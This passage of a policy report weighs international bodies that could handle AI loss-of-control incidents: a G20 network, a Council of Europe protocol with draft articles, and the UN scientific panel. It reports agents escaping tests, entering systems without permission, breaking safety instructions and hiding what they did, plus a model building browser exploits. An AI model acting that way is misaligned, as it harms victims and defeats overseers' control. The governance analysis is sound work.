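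Some of these offices may not want the job. Companies and foreign governments talk to them partly because the offices measure things and do not punish anyone. Taylor describes the British institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. An office that helps raise an alarm about a company may find it harder to get access to that company's next model.

Aviation offers a partial answer. Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and other authorities deal with blame. The Network's assessments could describe what an agent did and how to stop it, and leave any penalty to regulators. This would protect the scientists' reputation for fairness, though a company whose share price fell after an alert might still see the assessment as a penalty. Aviation investigators can also usually rely on the law to obtain wreckage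 and flight recorders, whereas the Network would depend on companies to share their logs voluntarily.

### What if a company refuses?

This weakness would be the hardest to repair. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee that questioned Burnham, also complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

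The Network could publish the names of companies that refuse. That might shame a company that sells itself as responsible, but a less careful one could ignore it. The Financial Stability Board cannot compel banks either. It relies on its members to do that, and the Network could work the same way if each member's government gave a national authority the right to demand reports and logs. The EU's AI Office already has much of this power for models on the EU market.

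Britain seems to be taking these steps in the opposite order. It plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids rules that might soon clash with those of other countries. But Britain, the country most likely to lead the Network, could then ask others at the G20 to commit to incident reporting before it has the power to require it from developers at home. A short British law covering only incident reports would make its proposal more credible without prejudging the rest of the compact.

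### Which duties the Network could carry

With this remit, the Network could fully take on the duty to warn. That would be its largest gain, and most of the work needs only contact points, staff on call and permission to speak. It could also watch more widely by using incident reports as well as tests, though it would still miss incidents that a company managed to hide.

The network could convene experts within hours, but only governments can summon ministers, so the G20 presidency would have to promise to hold an emergency call whenever the secretariat asked for one. The presidency changes every year, and a future holder might be less willing to do this.

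When nobody else acts, the Network would be a provider of last resort for information only, because it could not order a shutdown.

Holding the network accountable for failure would depend on the leaders reading the yearly report. They can't rely on national parliaments to do this for them. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the British institute, and nobody confirmed the request for almost two months. Critics could at least check the network against the deadlines in the remit. They could also ask for the head of the secretariat to be replaced, but a state harmed by a late alert would have no claim to compensation.

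## Could a protocol to the Council of Europe AI treaty assign the risk?

States could add a protocol to the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The protocol would legally bind every state that ratified it, whereas a remit for the Network would rest on political promises that a new government could drop without breaking any law. But the convention is not yet in force, and its exemptions cover much of what went wrong in 2026.

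### Who has joined the convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey, Ukraine and all 27 EU countries, and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Negotiations on the AI treaty began in spring 2022 and took about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The United States, Canada, Japan and eight other non-members took part. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the members' governments, adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

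The treaty aims to keep the development and use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Its principles are deliberately general. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this to a 2020 feasibility study, which gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed duties could be premature, states would join a looser treaty more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

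The Council's members, the EU and the 11 non-members that helped negotiate the treaty can join now. Any other state, such as China or India, needs an invitation, which the Council can send only once the treaty is in force and every party agrees.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. No EU country has signed in its own name, so the three will probably come from the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

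The United States signed the treaty under President Biden. In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell (2025) considers the Trump administration highly unlikely to ratify it and warns that other states may follow the US lead.

### What the articles require

*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints the treaty with its official explanatory report. Article 16 comes closest to a duty to monitor AI risks. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including tests before first use where appropriate. Each party must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But each party makes that assessment for itself, and the clause covers only uses, so it would not stop a company from training a model that nobody could control.

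Article 25 requires parties to exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in private companies, but only "as appropriate". It sets no deadline and names no office to receive the information.

Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The Council's Secretary General can call it whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The Conference can interpret the treaty and make recommendations, but these do not bind anyone. Hoxtell points out that the treaty has no clear procedure for checking compliance and leaves the Conference to design one.

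The rules for companies are looser still. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary under the explanatory report. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act.

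The treaty also has three exemptions, which would have affected the Hugging Face incident in different ways even if the United States had been a party.

| Provision | What it allows | Effect on the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Voluntary measures instead of the treaty's principles | Washington could have relied on OpenAI's own promises |
| Research exemption | No duties for systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights | Might have excused the prototype |
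| National security exemption | No duties for activities that protect a party's security interests | Probably none, because OpenAI ran the test for itself |
| National defence exemption | Military matters fall outside the treaty | None |

The research exemption would have caused the most trouble, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. A lawyer for the victim could argue that the exemption did not apply, because a test of hacking skills with the usual refusals reduced plainly had the potential to interfere with people's privacy. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a closed test. Governments might still be arguing about this long after the attack ended.

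The national security exemption would matter more in other cases, such as tests by the British AI Security Institute. The institute is a public authority, so the treaty would normally apply in full to its tests, including those in July 2026 in which models acted against outsiders. But because the institute works on national security, Britain could claim that the tests were exempt.

Even without its exemptions, the convention would not require anyone to warn another government within a set time. A protocol would have to add that duty as well as close the gaps left by the exemptions.

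### How states would make a protocol

The convention has no article on protocols, but its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. An additional protocol would leave the convention itself unchanged, avoiding the veto each party has over amendments, which take effect only when every party has accepted them. The explanatory report suggests keeping amendments for minor changes and using amending protocols for major ones.

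The process would probably run as follows:

1. A government or the Conference of the Parties proposes a protocol, and the Committee of Ministers gives a group of government experts a mandate to draft it.
2. The experts negotiate the text. Non-European states can take part, as they did for the convention.
3. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion. The ministers' deputies agreed to send it the draft convention on 20 March 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the ministers adopted the final text two months later.
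4. The Committee of Ministers adopts the protocol. Only the 46 members have a vote.
5. States sign and ratify. The protocol itself sets the number of ratifications it needs.

A non-European state would be bound only if it ratified the protocol, and it would normally have to join the convention first. The Council's treaties can spread well beyond Europe, but this can take decades. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party to the Council's Cybercrime Convention in May 2026 (CADE, *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime*, 2026), more than 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

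The two protocols to the Cybercrime Convention give an idea of how long this takes. The first, on racist and xenophobic material online, opened for signature in January 2003 and took effect in March 2006. The United States joined the convention but not this protocol, which conflicts with US protections for free speech.

The second protocol lets police obtain electronic evidence from other countries faster, especially in emergencies. Negotiations began in 2017, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text in November 2021. Since it opened for signature in May 2022, 52 states have signed it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, but only four have ratified it. Serbia and Japan ratified in 2023, and the next state, Hungary, did so in February 2026. Global Security Mag (2022) reported that the protocol needs five ratifications to enter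 into force, so it is still not in force nine years after negotiations began.

An AI protocol would take effect in about 2032 if governments started on it in early 2027, negotiated it as fast as the AI convention, and ratified it as fast as the first cybercrime protocol. At the pace of the second cybercrime protocol, it would not take effect before 2036.

### Ozone and Chernobyl

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best-known case of a protocol that added firm duties to a weak framework. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised mainly to cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying ozone. Formal talks on a protocol began in December 1986, and states adopted it in Montreal the following September. They agreed to freeze their use of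 the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The protocol took effect in January 1989.

States adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, took effect in September 1988. So governments could negotiate a protocol to the AI convention before the convention enters into force.

The Montreal Protocol also let parties tighten the cuts by majority vote, without a new round of ratification, and restricted trade in CFCs with states that stayed out. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This threshold made sense because cuts by small users would have achieved little. A similar threshold would be a mistake for AI incident reports, because even a few states can usefully warn each other, and the United States or China could stop them from starting.

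The politics were also much easier in 1987. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the United States led the push for controls. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits by then and could hope to sell the substitutes. The American government now opposes new international oversight of AI, and the leading American AI companies have no safer product to sell in place of frontier models.

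The treaty that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident is closer to what an AI protocol would do. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told other countries only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to report an accident that could affect its neighbours, and the International Atomic Energy Agency to pass on the information. The convention needed only three states to take effect, and it did so on 27 October, six months after the explosion. A short treaty can therefore quickly give an existing body a duty to warn, although it took a disaster to make states act that fast.

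### A protocol in seven articles

An AI protocol could be almost as short:

1. **Definition.** Loss of control means any event listed in the annex, whatever the system was meant to do and whether or not it has been released.
2. **Assessment.** Each party shall require developers on its territory to test frontier models for signs of loss of control before using them internally or releasing them. It shall consider suspending work on any model that its developer cannot reliably stop.
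3. **Notice.** Each party shall notify the lead body within 24 hours of the first alarm, and shall require companies to report in time for it to do so.
4. **Lead body.** The Network shall receive notices, warn all states that may be affected, and publish a yearly account of its performance. The parties may replace it by a two-thirds vote.
5. **Emergency meeting.** If the lead body or any two parties ask, the Secretary General shall convene the parties by video within 24 hours and invite the state where the system is running, even if it is not a party.
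6. **Review.** The parties shall review the annex every year. A change that two-thirds of them support binds every party that does not object within 90 days.
7. **Exemptions.** The research exemption does not apply to this protocol. National security does not excuse a party from giving notice, but it may leave out classified details. The duties cover private companies, whatever a party has declared under the convention.

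The first article would use the same annex as the model clause. The second goes further than the convention by covering models that a company is still developing. When the convention deals with bans, it covers only uses of AI.

The Network would have to accept the job, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a body without its consent. It would also need the permanent secretariat proposed in the draft remit. If its members refused, the parties would have to name another body with people who can read an agent's logs.

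No wording of the seventh article could extend this protocol to a military AI system that escaped, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from all its work. Similarly, the Chernobyl treaty does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report these voluntarily, and states with military AI could make a similar declaration.

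If this protocol had been in force in 2026, with Germany as a party but not the United States, Germany would have had to report the takeover of the German website as soon as someone there raised the alarm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have gone unreported, because both companies are American. The lead body could still have acted on Hugging Face's public announcement, but it could not have obliged the United States to find out who was responsible.

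### A new convention for global AI risks

States could write a new treaty for the purpose instead of adapting a human rights treaty. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. The paper outlines nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and suggests starting with one on public safety that would cover weapons and loss of control.

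That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk:

- Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence under global standards.
- Systems with higher but tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

Five bodies would run the scheme: a political council, a scientific commission, a standards and monitoring agency, the joint laboratory and an adjudicator. States could adapt existing institutions for these roles. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the scheme highly ambitious. They accept that it needs better ways to detect large training runs and dangerous capabilities, and that states may not want to join institutions that limit their own AI industries.

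The CIGI plan has two advantages over the Council of Europe route. It would treat catastrophe as a main subject instead of fitting it into human rights law, and China could help write it from the start. But it would do much more than assign a risk. Its agency to monitor compliance and its laboratory with exclusive rights to the most dangerous models come close to the central agency that a narrow protocol is meant to avoid. None of the five proposed bodies is assigned to warn governments about an incident in progress, and the lack of such warnings is the most obvious gap today.

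Smaller versions of the idea exist. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas favour a broad framework convention with specific duties only where states already agree. Incident reporting could qualify, since both the September appeal and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact call for it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a single framework instrument with annexes for governments to negotiate. Either could hold the seven articles above, but governments would first have to agree on the rest of the instrument.

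### Objections to the Council of Europe route

Critics can fairly say that a human rights organisation should not manage escaped AI agents. The Council's officials are mostly lawyers and diplomats, and evidence from humanitarian work suggests that others will not trust a coordinator without operations of its own. The protocol would therefore leave technical work to the lead body and give the Council only the legal and diplomatic work. The Council has some experience of this division of labour. Under the Cybercrime Convention, every party has a contact point that its national authorities staff day and night. The Council also employs scientists when a treaty calls for them, as it does at its medicines directorate in Strasbourg.

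A harder problem is that the states hosting most frontier developers would probably not join. China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only if every party agreed. The United States is unlikely to ratify even the convention. Canada, the EU and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could join, but the parties still couldn't use the protocol to obtain most of the relevant logs and would mainly learn about incidents from victims. They could let other states take part in the warnings without joining, since the convention already encourages parties to include non-parties when they exchange information.

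Ratification is also too slow for a technology that changes within months, but governments have two ways to begin earlier. One is provisional application, in which states agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it takes effect. In 2009, while Russia was holding up a reform of the European Court of Human Rights, other Council of Europe members began applying parts of it. Under an AI protocol, states could keep contact points open and exchange warnings from the day they signed. Some constitutions require parliament's approval even for provisional application, and a state can normally end it by giving notice. It also cannot make companies report unless national law already requires them to.

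The other way is voluntary adherence, in which governments could announce that they will follow the notice rules while the text is still a draft, and companies could promise to report under them. This would show which deadlines work before they are fixed in law. But a company could abandon its promise when an incident became embarrassing, so early adherence, though useful as practice, is a poor substitute for ratification.

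### Which duties a protocol could assign

The duty to warn suits a protocol best, because a protocol would legally oblige states to report and give the lead body written authority to pass warnings on. A protocol could also assign the duty to convene more firmly than a remit for the Network could, because the Secretary General would have to call governments together on request and would not depend on a supportive G20 presidency.

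A protocol could assign only part of the duty to watch. Parties would have to make developers test their models, but the lead body would see only what those parties sent it. Parties could also promise to order a shutdown on their own territory when the lead body asked. That would make it easier for the lead body to act when nobody else does, but it would not help with an agent running in a state outside the protocol.

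A protocol would make a state's failure to report a breach of international law, which no AI arrangement does today. Enforcement would be weak, because the convention leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation and gives no court the power to decide them. A state harmed by a late warning could embarrass the state responsible before the Conference of the Parties, but it could not count on compensation. The lead body would answer to the same Conference, which could replace it.

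## Could the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue take charge?

A Council of Europe protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and China could not join without an invitation. The UN already has two AI bodies that serve all 193 of its members. The Panel gathers evidence and the Global Dialogue brings governments together, which is some of the work a designated body would do. But the General Assembly designed both to inform governments, and neither has a role in an emergency.

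### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN General Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025 in a four-page resolution adopted without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

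The Panel's job is to assess "existing research related to the opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. It must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". Its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part, and two co-chairs write a summary. Before the next meeting, in May 2027, the co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which states decided to create both the Panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027,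 when states may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

The resolution does not mention catastrophe, loss of control, incidents or emergencies. The closest it comes is to list "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and "robust human oversight" of them among the Dialogue's topics.

The resolution also limits both bodies to "the non-military domain". In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took this to exclude autonomous weapons and, to the extent that it concerns the military, the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. An owner built on the Panel would therefore have no authority over some of the worst kinds of misuse, or over a military AI agent that escaped.

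### The Panel's work so far

In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Panel's 40 members, whom Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States and Paraguay voted against. An American delegate called the selection nontransparent and, according to the Inquirer, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Two Americans nevertheless serve on the Panel, as do two Chinese experts.

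The Panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven domains, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists as:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- Economic effects
- Security, systems and the environment
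- Human rights, information and democracy
- Culture, personal flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- Management, governance and reliability

Catastrophic risk is a small part of this. The Panel warned that AI's capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio went a little further at the launch, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

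The July report named several subjects for later briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. After the Hugging Face incident, the Panel changed its plans and made loss of control the subject of its first brief, published on 21 September. The Panel can therefore respond to events without asking permission, but it had no obligation to respond to this one.

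The brief came out 75 days after the main attack began and 62 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. That is fast for a committee of 40 scientists, and the Panel probably couldn't have finished much sooner, because METR didn't publish its investigation until August. But it is far too slow for a warning, and the remit proposed for the Network would give experts three days.

The Panel used the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It had no power to demand OpenAI's logs, so the limits on METR's investigation also limited the Panel's work. The July report had already described the wider problem that government experts mainly receive the test data "that developers choose to share".

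The Panel saw OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It concluded that stopping this attack does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. The Panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to estimate its probability or timing, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

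The Panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which directly supports the case for an international owner. By September, at least five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, held evidence about agents that had broken out of tests or entered systems without permission.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the brief blamed the wrong party, because the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route when a system has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They also objected to passages that seem to give the agents motives, such as one saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. They would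 rather make companies liable for such failures than look for technical fixes.

They are right that wording can shift blame from a company to its software. But the Panel did fault OpenAI's security, and it discussed liability, including how hard it can be to establish causation or reasonable care. Issuing a warning doesn't require deciding who is to blame, so the dispute matters mainly for an owner that also has to say who failed.

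### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the main attack on Hugging Face began the next day. The Dialogue drew over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

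The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw governments converging. These are that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, that unequal access to computing power and skills determines who benefits, that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, and that nobody can govern AI alone. None of these points is about loss of control.

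One strand of the meeting dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its leaders were Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, published in Fortune that September, they wrote that the delegates had found some common ground on mechanisms for governing AI (Finlay, 2026). Their own list of common rules was more specific: independent tests against agreed thresholds before release, published safety protocols, and monitoring and reporting of incidents after deployment. Monitoring after deployment would have missed the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were still in testing.

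Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also described a gap between the two UN bodies. The scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks "with no structured way to talk to one another". The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, but governments don't have to respond to it. They proposed three steps that the UN could take at once:

1. Create a formal channel for the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027.
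2. Write a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles and the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024.
3. Set up a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part, like the one that supports the climate panel.

These would make the Dialogue a better meeting. They would not give anyone the job of answering the telephone when an agent escapes.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

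On 23 November 2026, at the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua reported that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other. He suggested that governments start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

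He repeated the request in the Security Council the next day and gave the two bodies a part in it. He said the Dialogue lets every country speak and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, so states "must use them to build effective cooperation", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not name a body to carry out the oversight in either speech, as reported by Xinhua.

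The deadline is ambitious. States needed 11 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325, which only set the terms for a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, allAfrica noted, so his successor will have to keep pressing states to meet the deadline.

States are certainly paying attention. At the Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The major powers had set out their positions two months before Guterres's request, at a Security Council meeting on 23 September that France called and where Bengio spoke. Tan reported them as follows:

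| Country | Position in September |
|---|---|
| France | States should make common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI |
| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are open, and prepare better for accidents |
| China | States should cooperate and give development and security equal weight |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus |
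| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause |

Only France clearly favours what Guterres later requested. Russia insists on consensus, which would let any one state block a framework, and the White House has since said it will press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies.

### What would have to change

The Panel carries out part of the duty to watch, using evidence that others publish. It also warns governments in general terms that a danger is growing, but it has no procedure for alerting them that an AI agent is currently out of control. The Dialogue convenes states on a fixed date. Neither body steps in when no one else acts. States can criticise both in the Assembly, but could not fairly blame them for mishandling a loss of control, because neither has a mandate to handle one.

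To take responsibility for catastrophic AI risk, the Panel would need access to data, a way to issue alerts, a secretariat on call and a standing mandate on loss of control over AI. The Dialogue would need a way to meet in an emergency.

| Change | What the Panel could do itself | What needs a decision by states |
|---|---|---|
| Standing brief | Form a working group and update the brief on a fixed schedule | A resolution, if future members are not to drop it |
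| Access to data | Ask companies for evidence and publish who refused | National laws that oblige companies to answer |
| Alerts | Publish a short factual brief within days | A resolution allowing it to assess unverified reports and advise states on protecting themselves |
| Secretariat on call | Very little | A resolution and money |
| Emergency meeting of the Dialogue | Nothing | A resolution, because the present one provides for a single yearly meeting |

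The standing brief would be the easiest for the Panel to take on, because it already posts updated versions of its September brief at the same address and the resolution lets it form working groups as needed. The Panel could add each new incident as evidence emerged and look for patterns across companies, which no developer can do with only its own logs.

Getting data would be the hardest part, because a new General Assembly resolution could not compel anyone outside the UN to provide it. The Assembly can instruct UN staff, but it can only make recommendations to states and has no authority over companies. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. Companies would also reasonably worry about giving records of a successful attack to experts from about 38 countries, some of them hostile to each other. The Panel could reduce that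 worry by letting safety institutes examine the records and asking only for a summary.

An alert function would stretch the Panel's present mandate too far. The Panel's task is to analyse existing research, and there would be none on an incident that began that day. Telling governments to block a service or cancel passwords would also be hard to reconcile with the Panel's "non-prescriptive" role. The resolution provides for secretariat support only "within existing resources and mandates", plus voluntary contributions. Most of the Panel's members have other jobs, so other people would have to provide overnight cover.

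The Panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". States could set them at any time, but 2027 is a convenient year to do so. The co-chairs of the May Dialogue could make loss of control a priority area in their consultations, and the Assembly could then add the new tasks to the Panel's terms at the review that autumn, around the time of Guterres's deadline.

### Universal membership without leverage

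The UN's main advantage is that it can reach every government. Officials in a country outside the Network might not know to expect its alerts, or might see them as messages from a Western club. A UN alert would avoid these problems, and any state could, as a UN member, report an AI agent's attack on its systems.

But a majority in the Assembly has very little control over frontier AI. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Washington lost the February 2026 vote by a margin of 115 but gave up nothing, because the Panel had no authority over American companies before or after it.

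Supporters can reply that the United States could not stop the Panel from being useful. Within seven months of the vote, the Panel had started work, recruited American scientists and explained an American company's failure to the rest of the world. The same majority could give it a standing task on loss of control. That would be enough for work the Panel can do with public evidence. But it needs the US government's help to get logs and early notice, and each vote won over American objections probably makes that help less likely. Waiting for consensus also has a drawback, since a resolution that satisfied both Russia and the United States might contain little beyond a request for another report.

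### Should scientists also raise the alarm?

Making the Panel responsible for warnings as well as science could damage the science. An alert about an American or Chinese company would annoy a powerful government, and the Panel depends on governments for its appointments, money and survival. An alert in the summer of 2027 would come only months before states decide on the Panel's future. Members might start to soften their wording without anyone ordering them to.

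In March 2009, Italian officials used a meeting of leading scientists to send a message that the evidence could not support. They called the meeting after months of small earthquakes around the city of L'Aquila, partly to calm residents. The scientists' views on the probability of an earthquake were defensible, but an official told the public that there was no danger. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court cleared the scientists two years later.

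The Panel does have some protection from political and commercial pressure. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, the UN does not review or approve its findings, and the staff who help draft its texts answer to the Panel on their content. The July report needed only broad agreement, so one reluctant member could not hold it up. These rules suit a report that takes months, but they would help less in an emergency, when the Panel would have to act within hours while companies and governments pressed it directly.

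The climate panel avoids the problem by staying out of emergencies. It is the model for the Panel's "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports, and its first assessment, in 1990, helped governments negotiate the 1992 climate convention. But it has never issued a storm warning, which is the job of weather services. The World Meteorological Organization designates some of these services to cover whole regions. The US National Hurricane Center in Miami tracks hurricanes for the Caribbean and Central America as well as the United States, and Japan's weather agency does the same for typhoons in the western Pacific.

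States could divide the work on AI along the same lines. The Panel would keep the standing brief, study each incident afterwards and advise on which events the annex should list as reportable. An operational office with testers on duty, such as the secretariat proposed for the Network, would send the alerts, so the Panel could judge them without defending its own decisions. That office would report once a year to the Dialogue, where countries such as Barbados or Kenya could ask why a warning had come late. The Assembly would need to add only a few sentences to the Panel's terms, but it would still have to persuade the office's members to accept the job.

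## Should the owner be a club or open to every state?

The UN can reach every government but has little power over the two countries where companies build most frontier models. A designated body could instead start as a club, open only to states that meet a condition such as hosting a frontier developer or accepting certain rules. The choice depends on where a dangerous system could come from and what the members would do together.

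### Where the capability lies

Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed customs records in October 2026 and found that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Large American cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and some of their machines are abroad.

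Only a few companies turn that power into frontier models. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google DeepMind, based in London, competes with them, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. A club of the United States, China and Britain would therefore include the home states of nearly every frontier developer.

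More states could soon belong on that list. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the past year's sales account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so a country that starts buying late can still build up a large share. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that a group of other countries could pool their computing power and produce frontier models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries outside the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available in those countries, because it includes people who left long ago for American companies.

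Dangerous abilities also spread to countries that have never trained a model. In an offline test, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, study security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, although the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model and lose control of it.

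### The weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful landowner. Economists call this weakest-link protection. Preventing a loss of control is similar if one escaped AI system can harm every country.

Suppose that each state that hosts a frontier developer has some chance p of preventing a disaster over a given period, and that the states succeed or fail independently. The chance that all n of them succeed is then:

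P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each state has a 95% chance, three states give 86% and ten give only 60%.

By contrast, having more members makes a warning more likely, because only one state needs to notice an escaped agent and tell the rest. If each of n states independently has a 30% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Number of states | Chance that none has a disaster (95% each) | Chance that at least one notices an escape (30% each) |
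|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 66% |
| 5 | 77% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |

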